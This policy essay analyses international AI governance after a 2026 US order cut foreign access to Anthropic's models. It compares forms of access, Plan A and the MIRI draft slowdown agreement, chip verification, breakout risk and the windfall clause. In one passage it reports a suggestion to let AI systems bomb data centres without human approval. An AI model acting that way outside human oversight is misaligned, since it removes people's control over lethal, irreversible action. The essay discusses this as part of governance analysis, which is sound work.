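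Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described it as an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. The order made no exception for allies. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

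The allies responded by talking about self-reliance. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported the cut-off as a "wake-up call". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, told Washington that Europe was a reliable partner and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls in South Korea to build a domestic model and use the country's place in the chip supply chain as leverage. Korea makes most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, so it is one of the few countries that could threaten to withhold something in return.

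Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions qualified, and the headline of The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) identifies them as American. ENISA did not get access until September, a delay that the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts at three months. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an EU spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said the agency was now testing the model. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

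Nothing suggests that ENISA or the EU had to accept a limit on AI development in return. The EU negotiated with a company that its own government could overrule within hours. India had fuel at Tarapur when American deliveries became unreliable, and that dispute took years, but a customer of a hosted model has no stock to use if access is cut off.

Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process would help foreign governments a little. They would also need advance notice of any block, and someone outside the US government to judge whether the reasons for it were good enough, before they could rely on an access guarantee.

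### What each form of access gives away

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post about benefits that the United States could offer, lists many ways to limit access to a model. The supplier could share a model that does only medical work, or one that is one to three generations old. It could also filter the model's answers, monitor its use, limit its speed or keep the power to cut the user off. How much a recipient can do on its own depends mostly on where the model runs and who holds the weights.

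| Form of access | What the recipient can do | How the supplier can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Ask the model questions and build products on it, subject to the supplier's filters | Close the account, which takes effect at once |
| Local hosting on secured hardware | The same, while keeping its data in the country | Stop renewing the keys that unlock the model |
| Chips | Run any model it has, and train new ones | Stop selling new chips and spare parts, while the old ones keep working |
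| Downloadable weights | Run, copy and modify the model without supervision | No way to withdraw it |

Even a hosted service transfers some capability, because the user can train its own model on the answers. But the user doesn't get the weights, and the supplier can watch for suspicious use.

Under secured local hosting, the supplier sends encrypted weights to a data centre in the recipient's country. The chips decrypt them only inside a protected area, after a remote server has checked that nobody has altered the hardware or software. The supplier can require the chips to get a new key at regular intervals. If a key lasts a week, the supplier can end access within a week. If it lasts six months, the recipient has time to find a replacement after a dispute, but also six months to misuse the model or try to extract it. A government with the machines in its own building can spend as long as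 it likes trying to break into them, so the supplier has to rely heavily on the protection.

Two governments could at least negotiate the length of the key. They could choose a long one for a model that helps hospitals and a short one for a model that finds software vulnerabilities or speeds up AI research.

Chips give a recipient much more independence, and several technical ideas might reduce the danger. A chip could need regular permission to keep working, as in local hosting. Limits on how fast chips exchange data would make it hard to join thousands of them for one large training run. A supplier could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so moving a chip 1,000 kilometres further away adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip.

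*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals, including Belfield's, depend on mechanisms that don't yet work well enough for governments to rely on, such as meters on chips, proof that a training run followed the rules, and verification that protects secrets. Until they do, a government that exports chips is mostly trusting the buyer. Restricting chips to running existing models also leaves a risk, since a good enough model can do AI research.

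A supplier can safely give access that it can later cut off, but a recipient that builds its public services on that access becomes dependent on the supplier. Making the access irrevocable removes the recipient's fear of being cut off, but may help it break out of the agreement. O'Keefe wants benefits that empower recipients but remain safe if a recipient leaves the agreement, and concedes that this may take new technical and political tools.

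For small countries, the conflict is less severe than it looks. The 1,700 chips in an exempt order under the Diffusion Framework would take nearly five years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. By then the frontier would probably have moved a long way, even under a slowdown. But the same chips could run many copies of an open-weight model for schools, clinics and ministries. A supplier could give such a country both the chips and access to a better hosted model. If a dispute ended the hosted access, the country's services would keep running on the open-weight model, at lower quality. This doesn't work for China or a large middle power, because the computing power they would need to feel secure is also enough to train a dangerous model.

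### The objection from poorer countries

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that conditional sharing would help the countries they call the Global Majority, which are mostly low- and middle-income. They mainly object that sharing can make recipients dependent. If the United States and China each share AI to win allies, recipients have to pick a side, and both rivals gain power. They argue that this would be worse than the same contest over foreign aid because fewer middle powers can offer an alternative source of AI than of aid.

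Earlier sharing schemes give poorer countries some reason for suspicion. These countries have provided genetic material for medical research and usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, including those for pandemics. The United Nations called for the exploration of space to benefit all humankind, but most countries still have little part in it. O'Keefe accepts that some people in the Global South understandably think programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short of their aims.

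Wiaterek and Snoeij want to find countries with enough bargaining power to set better terms. Their example is India, which they describe as the largest open market for technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. India could demand access to frontier models and what it needs to develop its own. That could work well on a company that wants Indian customers. It would have been less effective in June 2026, when the American government's order forced the company to give up customers.

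*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford working paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), proposes redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills while preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. They wrote it mainly out of concern that AI's current path will exclude billions of people, so its inclusion of non-proliferation suggests that advocates for poorer countries can accept safety conditions. The dispute is more about who writes the conditions, who judges compliance, and whether the recipient ends up able to do more than before.

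The last of these complaints could be made against the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield acknowledges that critics could see it as a repeat of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly dividing countries that are allowed a dangerous capability from those that are not. The Gulf states might also object to having to pass an inspection to keep buying chips that they can now get through a deal with the president. Most poorer countries would still be better off with a fixed rule than a personal deal, since few can offer Washington anything comparable to the UAE's investments.

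China also offers AI to developing countries, and O'Keefe expects its offers to come with fewer conditions. This competition should improve the terms for recipients. It also makes it harder for either supplier to insist on restraint, because a government that dislikes one's rules can turn to the other.

### What free Chinese models do to the offer

A guarantee of the latest model loses much of its value if delivery is slow. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best public closed models by about three months in general ability and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 had only the typical lead over open-weight models, the wait would have erased its general advantage and about half of its advantage in cybersecurity. Its lead was probably larger, because companies restrict unusually capable models.

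An offer of older models has almost no value now, because open models are three months behind the leader. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that a model one to three generations old could still be better than anything else a country could get. For that to be true, the leader would have to be well ahead of the public frontier, as it would be if it had kept several generations secret.

The cut-off in June also showed how fast competitors respond. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within about two weeks, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing had launched models that they presented as alternatives. These may not perform as well as the original, and a government that needs a model to protect its power grid would want to test them first. But a recipient that can switch to another supplier has less to fear from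 expulsion and less reason to keep its promises.

A group that rewards compliance with access to models can't do much about freely downloadable Chinese models while China stays outside. It can stop its own members from publishing dangerous weights, but it can't take away a Chinese model that a country has already downloaded. The group would need China to join, or to decide for its own reasons to stop publishing its best models. Either change would make guaranteed access more valuable, so a country that expects one might accept the group's rules now, even if the guarantee doesn't yet seem worth it.

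Free models may raise the value of chips, since a country with a good free model can put more chips to use. This is one reason to treat chips as a stronger inducement than model access, despite the greater risk.

### Should the United States trade chips for Chinese restraint?

Supporters of strict controls think chips are the most important advantage the United States has over China, and that selling them to China would help it catch up. CNAS recommends stronger enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment would use chips to make deals with countries that could side with either power, but would do more to stop smuggling into China. It warns that lifting controls for every country except China would let large-scale smuggling continue. Amodei also wants to keep the chips from China while seeking coordination with it.

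Belfield argues that the current controls cut China off from the best chips whatever it does, while the Secure Chips Agreement would at least let it earn them by accepting rules and letting others verify its compliance. But he thinks a first agreement would probably exclude China because of the general hostility between it and the US, Chinese objections to the controls and Western fears of espionage. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join, and notes that China has shown some willingness to prevent an AI catastrophe.

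The US has already relaxed some of its chip controls in exchange for money. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department wrote rules for case-by-case approval the next month. The rules set conditions on security and the number of chips, but didn't require China to limit its AI development. Selling chips now without asking for restraint is a mistake if the US wants to trade them for restraint later, because China will compare a future offer with what it can already get.

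It's also unclear how much China would concede for access. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, partly to support domestic manufacturers. A government that plans to make its own chips may see American ones as temporary help and a source of dependence, much as Iran came to see its share in Eurodif. The offer will become less valuable as Chinese chips improve. Belfield thought in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency. That would leave time to negotiate, but supporters of strict controls can use the same estimate to argue for waiting.

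*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that ordinary benefits would probably not be enough to get China to stop its most advanced work. China could fear that the United States would take a permanent lead and then break its promise. The United States might therefore have to share power, for instance by giving China a real say over how the United States uses its most advanced models. The post also suggests that both sides take small, reversible steps, so that China would at first pause its programme without dismantling it.

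Chips don't fit well into small reversible steps, since nobody can take them back once they are delivered. Letting Chinese companies rent computing power located in a third country would fit better. The host country could monitor large training runs and end the rental if China broke the agreement, but China would need to trust the host more than it trusts Washington. American critics would say that China was still getting the computing power, and Chinese companies would worry about foreigners reading their data.

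Whether to sell the chips themselves depends largely on verification. If inspectors could reliably see what a chip was doing, the United States would lose little by selling, and could stop further sales at the first violation. Inspectors can't do that at present, and more compute in China would leave them less time to catch a breakout, as in Gan's example. So it seems sensible to hold back the most advanced chips for now, while telling China exactly what limits and inspections it would have to accept to get them.

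## What two detailed slowdown plans offer other countries

Two plans set out the terms of a slowdown in far more detail than the proposals of autumn 2026. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story about Plan A, a policy under which the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The other plan is a draft agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published in November 2025.

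Both plans start with a deal between Washington and Beijing, and both need inspectors to watch nearly all of the world's AI chips. Plan A lets AI keep improving under supervision and spreads the results, so it has a growing benefit to offer other countries. Because the MIRI draft bans large training runs until somebody knows how to make stronger systems safe, it has much less to share and relies more on pressure.

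### An enforced tie

Under Plan A, the United States and China would first stop all new training. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. Alexander (2026), who wrote some of the scenario, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

Training would then resume under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep building and selling models, and customers anywhere in the world could use them. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the best human experts. For the next several years, huge numbers of systems at that level would work on alignment.

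A ceiling by itself lets a follower catch up with the leader. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay from inside METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that everyone can see whatever a company's own researchers can see, such as training code or a model's design, and can run the same experiments. Customers' data stays private, and the weights stay secret even from the researchers.

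*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, quotes Plan A's two reasons for keeping the weights closed. A secret project could use a downloaded model to speed up its own research, and in the scenario, getting from expert-level AI to superintelligence takes only two months. Terrorists could strip the safeguards from an open model and use it to design biological weapons. So a foreign laboratory would get the recipe for a frontier model, but would have to train its own copy in an inspected data centre.

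The United States and China would still have unequal computing power. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%, compared with 80%, 8% and 12% before the deal. China would go from a tenth of American compute to more than half. Two countries with equally capable models can still differ a lot in how many copies they can run.

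Plan A also limits how fast the American and Chinese economies can diverge. Alexander gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start, and having equally good AI models would do little to reassure China. The members would therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and cap their output of robots and chips at four times the previous year's.

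*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already has. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two. This seems right, since the cap matters much less at the start.

### Why China would accept, and why America would

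Plan A argues that China would consent to a slowdown because it expects to lose the race. In its scenario, the United States has a significant lead in AI capabilities by 2029, and its lead in compute will widen that gap. China also worries about losing control of AI, as the United States does, but an enforced tie would leave China better off even without that worry. Because China has little chance of winning the race, the benefit it is offered need not be very large to meet the joining condition.

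This depends on Beijing seeing things the same way. Estimates of the American lead in AI models in 2026 range from about three to eight months, and China already leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. A government that thinks it is rising would be reluctant to let American inspectors into all of its data centres to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. Defenders of the plan grant that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but say that Washington would then have more. That's true, but both governments must be willing to sign at the same time, and a deal would be easiest to reach if each thought it might well lose.

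Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, relays another doubt from a commentator called Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States but not a treaty that confirms American superiority. If this is right, Mowshowitz thinks there are probably no terms both would accept, though he adds that many peace deals looked impossible until somebody signed them. The planned split of compute, 35% for the United States and 20% for China, makes agreement harder, because Beijing could see formal acceptance of second place in what Washington would consider a huge concession.

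The scenario gives less support for the American side of the bargain because it assumes that America will do its part. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their interests. America's motive is that nobody in Washington can control what is happening while the race continues, and slowing down alone would give China the lead. The scenario argues that the deal benefits everyone who fears losing control of AI and everyone who fears a concentration of power, except the people who would get that power. It predicts that the leading companies will strongly oppose the deal.

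The METR essay says that full transparency would mean forcing the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. According to the essay, a more limited arrangement is likely in practice, in which outside auditors see information that the public doesn't. Auditors could reassure China about safety, but they wouldn't help a Korean or French laboratory catch up, so other countries would lose most of the benefit of full transparency.

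Daniel Kokotajlo's team wrote Plan A. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, he puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5 to 20%. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress.

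If so, the United States would lose less by going first than most people in Washington assume, though other countries joined its 1897 sealing ban only once they were paid. China's dependence on American ideas also makes published research more valuable to it. If American companies slowed down and published everything, China could catch up quickly, and the United States would have given away its main inducement before asking for anything in return.

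### Access, data centres and a share of the wealth

Under Plan A, the United States and China make the rules, and other countries join later as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They agree to follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI by itself.

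A promise is a weak guarantee if the giver regards it as a gesture. In the nuclear deals, suppliers broke even promises they had made in return for something. 80,000 Hours describes an agreement that would put some countries in a somewhat stronger position, since it would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would then have something to withhold, but countries such as Kenya and Peru would not.

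Published research would be the most useful benefit for middle powers. According to scenario passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, publication helps other companies reach the frontier because it gives them the core algorithms and makes it easier for countries to agree on a slower pace. The 45% of compute projected for the rest of the world is also a very large transfer. Davidson calculates that the world's total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Other countries' share would nearly quadruple while the total grew roughly ten-thousandfold.

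Nobody can take back published research, so countries that have read it have no reason to keep complying for its sake. But publishing research does make access to models more dependable. If companies in several countries sell similarly good models, a government that loses one supplier can go to another. After a cut-off like the American one in June 2026, the European Union's cybersecurity agency could buy a similarly good model from a European or Chinese company, unless the United States and China had agreed to cut the agency off together.

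A published paper isn't always enough to reproduce a result. A leading Indian company might describe its training data so generally that nobody abroad can work out what it did, and an Indian regulator might see nothing wrong. American and Indian officials would make similar complaints about each other. Inspectors could settle some of these cases by looking at the code. But poorer countries have few people who could use even a perfect description, so they would benefit from research transparency mainly through cheaper services.

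The share of wealth could matter more to them, but Alexander puts no number on it. The plan is much more specific about Americans, who would each get a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Paying the 2033 dividend to about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion. An additional 1% of that would give the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty about $120 each, and 1% of the 2035 total would give them nearly $7,800 each. Many readers think these growth forecasts are far too high, and they may be right, so a poor country would do better to ask for a fixed minimum as well as a percentage, as Canada and Japan did with sealskins.

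Anyone using the models would also be working under observation, because governments would get physical access to the traffic inside data centres to check what the chips are doing. Under the plan, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could carry a guarantee that nobody stores users' data. Another 100 million could carry a weaker guarantee, and a further 100 billion would have none. A ministry using these systems would have to trust that neither superpower was reading its work. European governments could set up their own auditing to prevent this, and might sell privacy as a service, but smaller countries would have to rely on others' assurances.

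### What Canada and Mongolia would be paid for

Plan A builds up an enormous stock of chips, which would make a new race much faster if the deal collapsed. To prevent this, the United States and China would each put their new data centres where the other could easily destroy or capture them, an arrangement the plan calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". In the scenario, China builds its data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips before they arrived. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia. Davidson adds that the chips would need regular permission from the rival power to keep running.

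Kokotajlo's reason for hosting data centres in other countries is that an attack on one in Mongolia is less likely to start a world war than an attack on one in Texas. According to hardlyworking1, both host countries in the scenario receive money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy in compensation.

These payments differ from the other benefits because the hosts are renting out a location rather than giving up an AI programme. The plan picks them because they are exposed to attack. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if the pitch is that Canada is a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem as long as the money is good.

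The money may well be good, but if the deal collapses, a host loses that income and may face foreign troops or missiles on the same day. Mongolia could reasonably ask for several years' payment in advance, held in a fund abroad, and for compensation if either power attacks. Mongolia also has no coast and borders only Russia and China, so American chips and spare parts would have to come through or over one of them, much as uranium for the fuel bank in Kazakhstan did. That exposure makes Mongolia useful to the plan, but it also means that China could interfere with American supplies long before anyone declared the deal over.

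The hosts would want the agreement to last more than almost anyone else, and they would have almost no say in whether it did.

### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as in the earlier plan for a single laboratory called MAGIC. The limit for further training an existing model is 10²³. Developers can carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ if they declare them and accept monitoring, and runs below 10²² are unrestricted. An international technical body would adjust these thresholds over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation.

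Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored facility. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 such chips would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. A university department or hospital could therefore keep a small machine without inspectors and stay far below the prohibited range.

Existing AI systems would stay in use, including models that took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train. The technical body could also allow exceptions in fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Most offices, schools and clinics would carry on much as they did on the day the agreement took effect, but they would miss the improvements they would otherwise have got. The drafters list these lost benefits among the agreement's drawbacks, along with the end of the American technological lead, some risk of authoritarian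 misuse, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets.

Research policy would be the opposite of Plan A's. Members would ban work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, so there would be no new frontier methods to publish. A laboratory that was behind when the agreement took effect couldn't legally catch up by training better models. Open models would keep the difference in quality small, but the companies that own the best models could keep selling them for years without a new competitor.

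A country that joined could keep buying chips for monitored facilities, while one that stayed out could buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. If a country that stayed out pursued dangerous AI anyway, it would face sanctions, then sabotage and the seizure of its chips, and as a last resort military attacks on its facilities. Members could face the same measures.

Leaving is also much harder under the MIRI draft than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member leave on three months' notice and keep everything it has received. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or disable them under supervision. Canada's reactor agreement with India had no such clause.

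| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier capability | Rises under a shared ceiling, then stops for some years at expert level | No training above 10²⁴ operations |
| Research | Companies publish it | Members ban the dangerous kinds |
| What other countries get | New models, data centres, published methods and a share of AI wealth | Existing models, smaller training runs and chips under monitoring |
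| What leaving costs | New data centres, and future benefits | Chips and chip-making equipment, with sanctions or force if the country resists |

### Would the members stay?

Plan A tries to keep countries in the agreement by making membership worth more every year. It predicts that an agreement under which nothing improves would collapse within a few years or decades. Alexander points to New START and the Iran nuclear deal as agreements that didn't last. If membership brings cures and rapid growth, a government that leaves has to explain to its voters why these have stopped.

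But the same growth makes leaving more attractive. In the earlier illustration, racing was worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 to the follower. Suppose that after some years of Plan A, published research and new data centres have raised the follower's chance of winning to 30%. Racing is now worth 30 − 4 − 2 = 24. If its rival immediately destroys those data centres, the follower's chance might fall back to 12%, which would make racing worth 6, minus whatever the data centres were earning. So the plan depends on the destruction being effective, and certain enough that no country leaves to test it.

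A faster race is also more dangerous for the country that starts it. If the follower's expected losses from accidents rose from 2 to 15, racing would be worth only 11 to it, even with its data centres intact. This risk deters racing only if the follower's government believes it is real.

The MIRI draft lets members keep roughly what they have and relies on deterrence to keep them from leaving. This could work for small and middle-sized countries, because they can't make advanced chips and no government would lightly start a secret programme if the United States and China had both promised to stop it by force. But these countries get little in return, and one that complies out of fear of an air strike, rather than because it has been persuaded, would probably be slow to report a suspicious data centre in a neighbouring country.

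The threats are much weaker against the two leading powers. Neither could safely bomb facilities on the other's soil, so each would stay in the agreement only while it thought superintelligence too dangerous to build. If a new US president decided that the risk was exaggerated, the draft would give him no reason to stay except the prospect of China racing too. That prospect may be enough, as it was for much of the Cold War.

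A modest secret project would also gain less advantage under Plan A than under a freeze. The forecasters estimate that a government hiding 1.5% of its chips under Plan A would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI rapidly improves AI. The most advanced legal AI would keep improving during that time, whereas under a freeze it would not, and the secret project would be catching up. *Plan A by AI 2040* warns that such estimates depend on guesses about how much compute a secret project needs. If the true amount is much lower, secret projects would seriously threaten both plans, and Plan A would have the added problem of having published the methods.

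In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down development. A shutdown would deprive other countries of most of the benefits they had joined for. They could protect themselves by getting the money and data centres early, but that would also give them more resources to break out of the agreement.

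### Rules without votes

Plan A describes in great detail how governments would monitor one another, but says very little about how they would decide what to allow. In one passage, a training practice is prohibited once most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Bodies like the World Trade Organization exist partly to avoid this, with procedures that let a weaker party win a case it would lose if bargaining power decided the outcome.

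The gap affects the two leaders as well. Each would give its main rival the means to wreck its economy. If they disagreed about a new training method, the plan has no step between arguing and destroying the data centres. China could also use that power for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance if it thought America's economy depended more on chips than China's did. There is no equivalent of the radar that detects missiles in flight, so a panel of experts would have to agree that somebody had started an intelligence explosion, and AI experts seldom agree.

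Defenders of Plan A answer that they would welcome a better structure, and that even a loose arrangement is safer than the present race. The second point is fair if the only alternative is no deal. But it doesn't help get the deal signed, because a government will want to know how it can lose a dispute before it puts its data centres in Canada.

Giving other countries votes would be a hard way to fill the gap. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want to leave the deciding vote to Brazil or the European Union, and China in particular would expect to lose if democracies voted together. The two could also agree to keep the inspections and drop whatever protects everyone else, such as privacy or a share of the wealth. The plan's defence is that several governments watching each other are less likely to abuse AI than one government or one company. That is probably right as an argument about tyranny,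 but it doesn't give a country such as Indonesia any way to object if its payment doesn't arrive.

Smaller powers could ask for protection that doesn't require a vote on everything. For example, a country could have a right to a fixed share of computing capacity, with an outside tribunal to decide whether it had broken the rules. South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan could insist on something like this before they agreed to restrict chip sales, because the two leading countries need their cooperation at the start and will need it less once the inspected data centres are full. The MIRI draft raises the same difficulty, because the same two countries lead its coalition and its penalties are harsher. But it has written limits, so a small country can tell in advance what it mustn't do.

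### If the deal collapses, how many can race?

Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. By his figures, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). Members would also know of published techniques that they had agreed not to use, and a member that cheated could start using them immediately.

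Sharing would also increase the number of possible racers, since Plan A wants companies in many countries to catch up. With two powers, each can hold the other's data centres hostage. If Europe reaches the frontier too, it presumably has to put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States then can't stop Europe without Chinese help, and China and Europe could race together against it. Each additional country that catches up adds more possible alliances of this kind.

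Davidson's greatest doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. Fear of retaliation, which deters nuclear attacks, would here deter the other side from punishing the cheat. If China destroyed America's data centres, it would lose its own, so it might prefer to join the race. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up weaker relative to America, because each side keeps its old chips in storage and China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. Davidson suggests making the threat more credible by letting AI systems bomb data centres without human approval, but Mongolia seems very unlikely to accept that, however much it was paid.

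*Plan A by AI 2040* replies that the danger may depend less on speed than on how much people know about alignment when the explosion starts, and ten years of open research should have greatly improved that knowledge. Some might also go slower than they could. Davidson himself thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese dominance. His objection is strongest for someone who thinks the present course is only moderately dangerous.

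Davidson leans towards stopping the growth of compute first and letting capability rise slowly through better software, since it's easier to add data centres later than to demolish them. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and large models that reason in plain language may be easier to supervise than small efficient ones. The leaders would also have few new data centres to offer other countries, and Canada and Mongolia would lose their rent. Poorer countries could still receive money and the use of models that run elsewhere, though neither would help them much in a race. The middle powers would lose the most, because Davidson's approach would stop production of the chips they want in order to feel independent.

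## What would bring trailing firms into a slowdown

Unlike a trailing government, which can rely on taxes, a trailing company has to keep raising money for chips and researchers. It does this mostly by telling investors that it will catch up, and a slowdown that preserves the current ranking makes that promise hard to believe. Even under a cap on capability, which lets trailing companies catch up, they may not win back customers who have built their products on the leader's model.

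Outside an agreement, the same company could sell or publish better models while its rivals wait. If one of those models caused a disaster, the company would bear only a small part of the damage, because its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. It therefore counts less of the expected accident losses in the joining condition than a government would, which makes racing more attractive to it.

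A slowdown has some appeal for a trailing company because training frontier models is expensive, and a business that earns little from them may be glad to put off the next one if everybody else does. But a company that holds back can also fall behind its rivals in raising money from investors. In September 2026 OpenAI ruled out going public that year because of safety concerns, a decision that Curry (2026), in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay*, observed might give Anthropic more room for its own offering. Anthropic filed to go public six weeks later, according to Fortune.

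### How the other developers responded

Anthropic's closest rivals welcomed Amodei's essay, and so did Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is further behind. Altman called outside evaluators inside AI companies a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI then disclosed that it had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Evaluators would make a slowdown easier to check, but admitting them doesn't by itself slow AI development.

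Smaller developers had more to fear from new rules than the leading ones did. In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mills (2026) cites Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, when describing how the leaders' proposals could protect their position against smaller rivals.

Open-weight developers kept releasing models. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web, and Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI. No limit existed at the time, and one that applied only at the frontier would probably have allowed both releases.

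### The windfall clause

The best-developed scheme for sharing AI companies' profits is O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. Companies would sign a binding promise, before anyone knew which of them would succeed, to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. What a company owed would depend on its annual profit before tax as a share of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration:

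| Annual profit as a share of world output | Rate on the profit within that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so crossing a threshold never leaves a company with less money. In the worked example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

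Payments today would be small. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company with $200 billion in profit would owe 1% of the $80 billion above the first threshold, or $800 million. The 20% rate would begin at a profit of $1.2 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had made that much relative to the world economy of its time.

The clause is meant to spread gains to the public, and a trailing company would receive nothing under it for holding back. The money might support people who lost their jobs to AI, or go wherever it would do the most good, through a body with safeguards against misuse. Companies would sign because the promise costs little unless they become extremely rich, and because it might please their staff, customers and governments.

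The clause could still slightly weaken the incentive to race. In the earlier example, where the follower has a 10% chance of a prize worth 100, having to give away a tenth of the prize would cut the value of racing from 4 to 3 (9 − 4 − 2).

To persuade rivals to hold back, the clause would have to pay the companies that did so, for as long as auditors confirmed their restraint. The payments would also have to start early, because a company can't pay its engineers this year out of profits that another company may earn in 2040. In one variant, a signatory would issue bonds that turn into shares if its profits pass a threshold, instead of promising cash. O'Keefe and colleagues would give these bonds to a non-profit, but a trailing company could hold them instead and perhaps borrow against them to raise money early.

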